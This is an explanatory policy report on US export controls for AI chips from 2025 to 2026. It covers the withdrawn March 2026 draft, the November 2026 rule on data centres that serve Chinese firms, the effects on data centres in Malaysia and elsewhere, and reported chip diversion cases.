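Nobody has published a count. The figure in circulation comes from the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin, who wrote that the number was unclear but that one chip industry source put it in the hundreds of thousands. They say the source has deep knowledge of the supply chain, but give no name, shipping records or breakdown by country. An unsigned paper that circulated in Washington just before the guidance claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Chris McGuire, a former State Department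 official, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying "at scale".

An Nvidia official, however, told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing, because Commerce had already imposed the licence requirement on Nvidia in a separate letter. That letter makes large direct sales by Nvidia unlikely, but it would not necessarily bind the server makers that buy Nvidia's chips and sell complete machines. Officials' concern was servers, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

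"Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000. If those were B200s, they would total 7.2 billion TPP, about nine times what the Diffusion Rule would have let one middle-tier country import under ordinary licences over three years. At 2 kW per chip, they would need 400 MW, twice the power of the Abilene campus at the end of 2025. That is a lot to install in a year, but not absurd given the capacity ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia. The estimate is best treated as one well-placed person's guess.

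Whether such sales were illegal is also disputed. The officials in The Next Web's report feared that the purchases had been legal, while the Washington think tank FDD (2026) concluded from the guidance that American firms had sold the chips illicitly. FDD's view follows if BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, but a prosecutor would have to explain why BIS took a year to say so clearly.

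McGuire said the Diffusion Rule's suspension had also freed TSMC and other chip manufacturers from extra checks on whether a customer was a front for a Chinese company, another gap that the guidance did not address. BIS returned to this issue, and to Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres, in the November 2026 rule.

### A draft that exempted nobody

On 26 February 2026 a draft of the promised replacement, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. A week later Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require US permission for nearly all exports of AI chips.

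The draft sorted buyers by the size of their orders instead of by country. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes three bands, measured in Nvidia's GB300 or its equivalent:

| Size of order | Terms in the draft | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | A faster review | Up to 3,800 |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | Clearance from Commerce before applying for a licence, disclosure of the buyer's business, possible inspections by US officials | 3,800 to 758,000 |
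| 200,000 or more for one company in one country | Security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in American AI infrastructure | 758,000 or more |

The largest buyers may not have had to meet both of the last two conditions, investments and security guarantees. Tom's Hardware lists them together, but Freifeld, working from a document Reuters had seen, describes investments "or" security guarantees and says only that the plan considered them.

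The French company that wants 20,000 H100s near Paris would have signed a certification under the Diffusion Rule, and in March 2026 it needed no licence. Its order equals about 5,300 GB300s in the draft's terms, so under the draft it would have needed clearance and then a licence, and American officials might have inspected the site. An Indian company with the same order would have faced the same procedure, but India would no longer have had a national cap. The draft was therefore tougher on the exempted allies than the Diffusion Rule and in some ways easier on ambitious middle-tier countries, but it was tougher on both than the rules BIS was enforcing.

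Only the largest allied projects would have reached the top band. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. If the threshold applied to each country separately, Nscale could have stayed below it by spreading the chips across several countries, though each site would still have needed a licence.

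The investment condition came from the Gulf deals, and the Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise that approach. According to Tom's Hardware, the Emirates' licences required a dollar of investment in America for every dollar spent in the Emirates. On the same terms, an allied company would have had to match its spending at home with equal investment in America.

### Why Commerce withdrew it

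The review office's website listed the draft as withdrawn on 13 March, 15 days after it was posted, without explanation. An administration official told Bloomberg that the discussions had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

The most likely explanation is a split within the administration. A former official explained it this way to Freifeld, describing differing views on how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. Remarks by serving officials are consistent with this. One White House official, quoted in an Axios report that Fudan cites, said the draft did not reflect Trump's statements on export controls or the administration's wish to encourage exports. Another called it "a very, very early set of ideas".

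Commerce was also in an awkward position because it insisted on 5 March that it would not return to the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" Diffusion Rule, while people who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the think tank Institute for Progress, thought the draft could help stop chips from reaching the wrong hands, but he objected that a worldwide licence requirement looked like a way to gain leverage over allies. Shares in Nvidia and AMD fell by about 2% on the day of the first reports, which probably hurt the draft's prospects, though there is no evidence that it decided the outcome.

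The withdrawal also prolonged the legal confusion. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, quotes the government's agenda entry for the draft, which shows that BIS planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule in the same document. After the draft was withdrawn, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for another eight months.

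### The tariff on chips that pass through the United States

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a few types of AI chips entering the United States. It can affect a buyer in an allied country only if the chips pass through the United States first.

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the definitions. A chip is covered if it falls into one of two narrow windows, each combining TPP with memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read and write its memory:

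- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 fits here.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X fits here.

The tariff does not cover the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. The B200 and B300 are not covered either, because they are far above both of the tariff's ranges. The tariff therefore does not apply to the chips that a new data centre in France or Japan would most likely order in 2026.

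Importers don't pay the tariff if the chips are for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies or several other domestic uses, so it falls mostly on chips that enter the country and leave again. Mayer Brown says that companies selling such chips to foreign customers will be affected "even if they are not exporting to China". An American reseller that imports $20 million worth of H200s from Taiwan and sells them to a hospital group in Germany would owe $5 million, and would presumably try to pass that on to the buyer. If the manufacturer ships the same chips straight from Taiwan to Germany, the tariff does not apply because they are never imported into the United States.

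The tariff was aimed mainly at China. Trump had said in December that 25% of H200 sales there would be "paid to" the United States. BIS's new licensing policy required testing in an American laboratory before export, which gave sellers a reason to bring China-bound chips into the United States, where the tariff could apply. Allied buyers had no such testing requirement, so they could avoid the tariff by changing the delivery route.

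### Export packages

The administration also wanted to sell allies more. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. On 16 March 2026, three days after the draft rule disappeared, Commerce's International Trade Administration invited companies to take part. Groups of American-led companies had 90 days from 1 April to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications.

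Fudan's analysis distinguishes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium must cover every layer and keep a standard package available worldwide. An on-demand consortium forms for a single opportunity and supplies only what that deal needs, which lets smaller firms take part. The Commerce Secretary chooses the consortia after consulting the Secretaries of State and Energy, among others.

The programme selects sellers and creates no list of exempt countries. It also runs separately from BIS's licensing. A chosen consortium may well find officials more helpful when it applies for a licence, but sales to a buyer in Vietnam still require one. In 2026 a French company could already order the chips directly, so the programme makes buying more convenient for it but gives it no new permission.

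### Who joined Pax Silica?

Pax Silica is a group of states, led by the US State Department, that cooperates on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, Canada and the EU attended only as guests, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

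The group grew quickly. India signed on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026)). Sweden followed, and Norway then became the 15th signatory, according to GovConExec. Ten more countries signed in one week in June (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)), which is consistent with ITIF's count of 25 by August. The EU and Italy also joined.

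By then, 35 signatories had committed in a separate AI Opportunity Statement to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. That commitment covers their own laws, not chip supplies.

Membership gives no legal right to chips. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes the founding text as a declaration of intent and not a binding treaty. A seller's need for a licence depends on BIS's regulations, and in October 2026 these treated known partners quite differently:

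| Pax Silica partners | Place under the Diffusion Rule | Did an ordinary local buyer need a licence in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom | Exempted | No |
| India, Israel, Singapore | Middle tier | No |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Middle tier | Yes, apart from the Emirates' approved buyers |

The answers in the last column follow the country groups that BIS had used since 2023. Joining could still improve a government's standing in Washington, which gives a government that wants a favour from BIS a reason to sign.

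That gives little protection, as Singapore's case shows. In November 2026 Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, says the aim was to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. Both reports appeared on 16 November. Morrison Foerster note that on the same day BIS filed the rule that made Singapore a licence country because of the risk of diversion.

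## Who needs a licence under the rule of November 2026?

Under the November 2026 rule, a seller needs a licence if advanced AI chips are going to a restricted country. It also needs one if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed state. Earlier rules also restricted chips by country, but this one adds five countries to the list. The control on renting out computing power is new, and it applies in Japan and France as much as in Malaysia.

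In this rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The change follows an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip such as the H100.

The rule's authorship is also odd. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS officials still have to process the licences and answer questions about the rule.

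### Which countries are on the list?

BIS has repealed the worldwide licence requirement that the Diffusion Rule had substituted for the country-group requirements of 2023. As Morrison Foerster explains, it has also restored the 2023 requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Sellers to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan therefore still need a licence, as they already did in practice. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the Emirates, so the July 2026 list of approved buyers presumably still applies there.

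The repeal also settles which text governs new sales to India, Poland and Switzerland. A seller needs no licence to supply a locally owned company there, unless the company plans to rent the chips to Chinese customers on a large scale.

Five countries that did not need a licence under the 2023 rule need one under the November 2026 rule: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In its summary, BIS says they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable".

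Even small orders to these countries seem to need a licence, so a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo probably has to wait for US approval to import one server with eight H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a Malaysian university import up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, but that exception was part of the framework that BIS repealed. Morrison Foerster mentions one licence exception that survived, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers chips still in development, production or storage. It may help chip plants in Malaysia, but not a university that wants to use the chips.

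### Three cloud companies in Johor

Suppose an American, a Japanese and a Malaysian cloud company each order 2,000 B300s for a site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Each order has a total processing performance of 120 million and needs about 4 MW of power. None of the companies has customers from China or the other arms-embargoed countries.

The American company's supplier needs no licence. BIS exempts chips bound for the five countries if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, so the company can also order through a Malaysian subsidiary. The exemption requires regular reports. Stan says the exempt companies must file them monthly, while the law firm Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which would normally be the American company's supplier.

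The Japanese company's supplier does need a licence. According to BIS's summary, the rule exempts only American buyers, and Morrison Foerster mentions no other exempt buyers in its account of the exclusion. Under the Diffusion Rule, the company could have applied for universal status because Japan was an exempted ally. It can still buy freely for a site in Osaka, but in Johor it gets no better terms than a local competitor.

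The Malaysian company's supplier also needs a licence. Of the three companies, only the American one can promise a customer a delivery date that doesn't depend on a BIS decision.

The exemption's scope is partly unclear. According to BIS's summary, it covers companies headquartered in the United States *or* with an ultimate parent there. Read literally, this would include a company with its head office in Texas and its parent in Tokyo, so a Japanese group might find it worthwhile to order through an American subsidiary. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for allies required both the buyer and its parent to be in a listed country.

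A Malaysian company that buys chips might also qualify for the exclusion if an American tenant uses all of them. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and the tenant may count as the end user. A careful supplier would not rely on that reading until BIS confirmed it.

### Why a list of countries was not enough

Until November 2026, BIS's lists determined where chips could be located but had little effect on who rented them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them abroad, as long as nobody in the supply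 chain knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use.

A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud group, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The chips were in a data centre of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The Malaysian government began preparing an advisory for data-centre operators after the United States targeted entities in the country.

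A data-centre owner in Osaka could have taken on the same kind of customer, and its supplier would have needed no licence either. If BIS had only added Malaysia to the list of restricted countries, Chinese companies could have moved their business to Japan, or to any other country where local buyers could still get the chips.

The Diffusion Rule would also have allowed much of this business, since the only rentals it restricted were those large enough to train the biggest closed models.

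### The control on data centres that serve Chinese companies

The new control, in § 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to chips bound for a data centre in any foreign country. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. The word "indirectly" matters because a Chinese developer may rent computing power through a reseller in Singapore, or pay another company to operate the chips for it.

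BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A supplier shipping servers to Marseille therefore has to ask the French buyer which customers will rent them.

The control also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts renting a significant quantity to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

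US export rules normally do not cover foreign-made goods whose share of American content is below a small threshold, known as *de minimis*. Morrison Foerster says that suppliers who build American chips into foreign products cannot rely on this threshold here if they know that the chips are going to a prohibited use.

BIS promises to review these applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial when Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries seek to buy chips for themselves. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting a large cluster in Johor than of owning one there. BIS may well refuse most of the rental applications anyway, and there are no decisions yet.

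Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside the control. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as computing power "located in foreign data centers". Wiley likewise concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. If that reading is right, the rule gives Chinese customers a reason to rent computing power in the United States, where the US government can more easily monitor them or cut off their access.

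### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance of more than 12 million. In chips, that allows a data centre to provide such customers with the following numbers before it needs a licence:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
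| GB200 (per Blackwell processor) | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred B300s fit in 25 servers and need about 0.4 MW. Any of the three companies in Johor would reach the threshold by renting a tenth of its 2,000 chips to Chinese customers. American officials were worried about much larger rentals. The 628 MW that ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia would power more than 1,000 times the permitted amount.

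The limit is low if the aim is only to stop the training of the largest models. On the assumptions used earlier for the Diffusion Rule, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000. But BIS says it also wants to prevent the running of advanced models that could support work on weapons, espionage or disinformation, and running a model for a limited number of users takes far less hardware than training it.

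It isn't clear whether chips rented to several Chinese customers count together towards the threshold. Suppose a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated companies from Shanghai. Their combined 900 chips exceed the threshold, but each company is well below it. Wiley says the limit applies to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Morrison Foerster also lists the method of adding up computing power among the main issues that the industry should consider raising in comments to BIS.

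### Linked data centres

BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between them. For example, an operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Batam, Indonesia, provides 12.7 million TPP and needs a licence if it runs the two sites as one system.

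A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator exceeding the licence threshold. This could work for running finished models, because each site can answer users on its own. Training one large model across ten sites is much harder, since the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run, and connecting them to do so could make them count as linked. It is less clear who would need the licence if the customer, not the operators, connected the sites.

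Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power they sell to customers from the arms-embargoed countries separate from the rest. This would make the amount easier to count, but operators would lose some of the efficiency they gain by linking their sites.

### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

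The exception for recommendations could cover a good deal of Chinese demand. ByteDance depends on recommendations for TikTok, and Alibaba depends on them for its online shops. Both companies also develop large AI models, which can use the same chips. An operator that relies on the exception therefore needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. It could limit the customer to recommendations by contract, but compliance would be hard to verify because cloud companies often can't see inside a customer's programs and may promise not to look.

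### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to these customers before the rule was published on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough, so an operator that applies in January needs BIS to decide within weeks, whereas G42's first licences took months.

BIS warns that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that a data centre would lose access to new chips. BIS does not mention fines for past business in the warning, but losing access would be a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next generation to stay competitive.

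The legality of the earlier rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of past projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Wiley finds that American export controls did not previously bar operators from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Companies could rely on opinions that BIS itself issued in 2009 and 2014.

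Sellers got a shorter grace period of 30 days for qualifying shipments already in transit when the rule took effect to arrive under the old terms.

### Checks on chip designers

The rule also affects companies that design chips and pay a factory such as TSMC to make them. The factory must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre AI chips in class 3A090.a, unless it can show otherwise by an accepted method. Without this presumption, a front company could order AI processors by describing them as something harmless.

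Designers that BIS treats as "approved" or "authorized" can get chips made more easily. For other designers' chips, BIS has now left factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Which ways remain depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS aimed the change at designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. A start-up there may find it harder to get even an ordinary advanced chip made if the factory can no longer easily show that the chip is not for AI.

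The new rule also removes the classification that the Diffusion Rule created for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Washington now controls who may use the hardware and has given up this direct control over the models.

### Ten countries under four regimes

The table shows how all four regimes treat the same order of 5,000 H100s for a locally owned company that has no special approval and no Chinese customers. The order equals about 1,300 GB300s in the terms of the March 2026 draft, just enough to fall in the middle band.

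| Country | End of 2024 | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft of March 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence | No licence, but a signed certification | Clearance, then a licence | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | No licence |
| Switzerland | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | No licence |
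| India | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | Licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | Licence |
| Brazil | No licence | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | Licence |
| Vietnam | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | Licence |
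| United Arab Emirates | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, counted towards the cap | Clearance, then a licence | Licence, unless the buyer is on the July 2026 list |
| China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Terms not public | Licence, with case-by-case review for some chips |

The entry for China reflects the January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it possible to export chips like the H200 there. BIS did not need the November rule for that change.

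Japan, Poland, Switzerland and India have ended up roughly where they started, but Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil have not. The Diffusion Rule put these three in the same tier as Poland and India, and the March draft would have treated all seven countries alike, so the November rule is the first to single them out. Malaysia no longer has a national cap, but buyers there can no longer count on BIS to presume approval for the first 50,000 H100s.

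Whether a supplier needs a licence to sell to a buyer in Japan or Poland now depends on the buyer's customers. If the same company intended to rent 1,000 of its 5,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing, its supplier would need a licence whichever country in the table the company was in. The Diffusion Rule made the buyer's nationality decisive, but the new control can restrict a wholly Japanese company operating in Japan because of a customer who rents its chips.

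### How a country can join the list

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five but must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The State Department, which usually advocates for good relations with partners, therefore need not be involved. BIS's summary explains how a country can be added but not how one can be removed.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It names several possible responses:

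- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a downgrade of the country's status in the export-control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved

A downgrade could affect much more than AI chips, because BIS uses the country groups for many other goods. The threat also applies to exempted allies. If Japanese data centres became popular with Chinese developers seeking to rent chips without licences, Washington could in principle put Japan on the same list as Malaysia. It would probably hesitate, because the controls on China's chip industry depend on some of the machinery Japan makes, which gives Japan more bargaining power than Thailand or Brazil.

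### Objections from industry and governments

Early complaints from industry were mostly about uncertainty. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls in Malaysia for guidance and support to help companies with the licensing requirements. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's changes were unexpected and will have major implications for a broad range of industries. Companies can send objections to BIS until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

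Malaysia's government has tried to comply and bargain at the same time. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should follow the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The position of these data centres matters a great deal in Malaysia, where much of the industry rents space and machines to foreigners.

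Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was firmer in parliament on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted a condition that American companies' chips made in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but rejected similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he told members. He had raised the matter with Trump at a summit in Manila.

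The condition Anwar described does not match the licence requirement, which covers AI chips entering Malaysia or being transferred within the country. He called the condition "subject to the existing agreements", so he may have been describing a separate trade bargain. His red line may therefore cause less conflict than it seems to. The rule does not forbid a Chinese company to build a chip factory in Malaysia, but it makes it much harder for that company to rent American chips in Johor, whether or not Malaysia consents.

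Morrison Foerster notes that the rule arrived amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China. Congress could still vote to overturn the rule, subject to a presidential veto, or write stricter limits into law. A statute would be harder to abandon than the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and set aside with a press release.

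## What have the rules done to data centres in South-East Asia and Brazil?

For several years American chip rules probably helped South-East Asia's data-centre industry, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them there instead. In November 2026 the United States restricted these rentals. Banks held back loans that month and suppliers reportedly stopped shipping servers, but it is too early to tell how many planned data centres will go unbuilt. In Brazil the main effect so far is uncertainty.

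### Why Johor grew

Malaysia's main data-centre hub is Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. The country as a whole has about 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

Tan reports that Malaysia had approved 117 data centres by November 2026, of which 55 were operating. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts the maximum power demand of all 117 at about 23,500 MW, an average of about 200 MW per site, compared with about 25 MW for the sites now operating. The total is a poor forecast of actual demand because operators may reserve electricity long before they have customers for it. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators do this to lock in the price, even at the risk of a penalty for power they never use.

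Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes the region's appeal to land, electricity, fast-growing digital markets and governments eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore also pushed business to neighbouring Johor when it halted new data centres in 2019 and allowed them again only on a small scale in 2022. Operators in Johor could still serve Singaporean customers with little delay.

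Most data-centre operators in South-East Asia rent space to tenants. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. The rest of the region's data centres are colocation sites, where the owner supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants supply the computers. The owners include regional conglomerates, such as Malaysia's YTL, and American private-equity firms, which own four of the ten largest operators. Bridge and DayOne, whose ties to China come mainly from their business with ByteDance, hold 35% of the capacity of the top ten.

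### How much of the boom did chip rules cause?

Malaysian approvals of data-centre investment rose from almost nothing in 2021:

| Period | Approved investment (billion ringgit) | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| 2022 to 2025 | About 289 | 18 |
| First half of 2026 | 95.8 | 48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 28 | 28 |

The figures for 2021 and the first half of 2026 come from Teoh. The other two rows were calculated by subtracting those figures from longer-run totals in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) and in Mustaffa's article. Xinhua's total for the period to mid-2026 is 385.7 billion ringgit, or $92 billion. These are approvals, and the companies won't necessarily spend the money.

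The boom followed the first US controls on China, but that doesn't show that the controls caused it. BIS issued those controls in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and demand for AI computing then rose almost everywhere.

The data centres' customers are better evidence of the rules' effect. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Garcia Herrero, an economist, links 32% of live capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, so outsiders can't identify the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity. She estimates the share at more than 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand.

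The chip rules could account for at most about half of Malaysia's live data-centre capacity, or 700 MW. The true figure is probably lower, because ByteDance and Alibaba have users and customers in South-East Asia and would have needed computers there anyway. Garcia Herrero's estimate also includes some capacity because of who owns it, regardless of who rents it. The controls on China explain little of the capacity that comes from American cloud companies and overflow from Singapore.

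Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and says two-thirds of the overseas rental demand goes to South-East Asia. The region would therefore supply about 15% of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

### The shocks of 2025

The Diffusion Rule would have capped Malaysia at about 50,000 H100s for three years. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, but in July Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower one restricting shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS didn't issue the draft at the time.

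That same month, following allegations of smuggling, Malaysia began to require permits to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. It doesn't require a licence to import the chips, and data centres don't have to disclose who uses them, so Chinese companies remained free to rent them. Nvidia separately barred its cloud partners from doing more than 49% of their business with Chinese customers.

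None of this seems to have deterred investors for long. Approvals in the first half of 2026 were more than two and a half times the average for 2022 to 2025. They then fell by about 40% in the third quarter, before the November rule. Approvals vary widely from quarter to quarter, so one weak quarter proves little, but it would be a mistake to attribute any further decline entirely to the rule. The industry already faced questions about financing and returns, as The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes.

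### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company and the parent of Speedmatrix, which ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. US authorities suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. No court has ruled on this, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out of Malaysia.

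The case is older than the November rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official chronology:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after identifying possible diversion.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local officers, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

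The "no sell" list evidently didn't cut off Megaspeed's supplies. Bloomberg found that the company imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia may not have sold them itself, since other companies build and sell complete servers with its chips.

In November 2026, House Democrats asked Commerce whether Nvidia had contacted investigators in the Megaspeed case and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

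On 24 November Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Three of the seven are in Singapore, two in Malaysia, and one each in Thailand and Indonesia. The group had a company in every South-East Asian country that BIS had just added to its licence list, which may partly explain why BIS chose those countries.

### How many chips reached China?

The estimates in circulation measure different things:

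| Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia servers that Megaspeed bought, wherever they ended up | Bloomberg's reporting |
| At least $11 billion in 2026 | AI servers that apparently reached China through other countries | Public trade statistics, analysed by SemiAnalysis |
| More than 1,500 MW | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | SemiAnalysis's supply-chain data, partly private |
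| Almost half of China's AI computing power | Smuggled chips plus those Chinese companies use remotely | Grunewald's estimate |

According to SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. That gap alone isn't evidence of smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes next. A Taiwanese server that travels to China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely.

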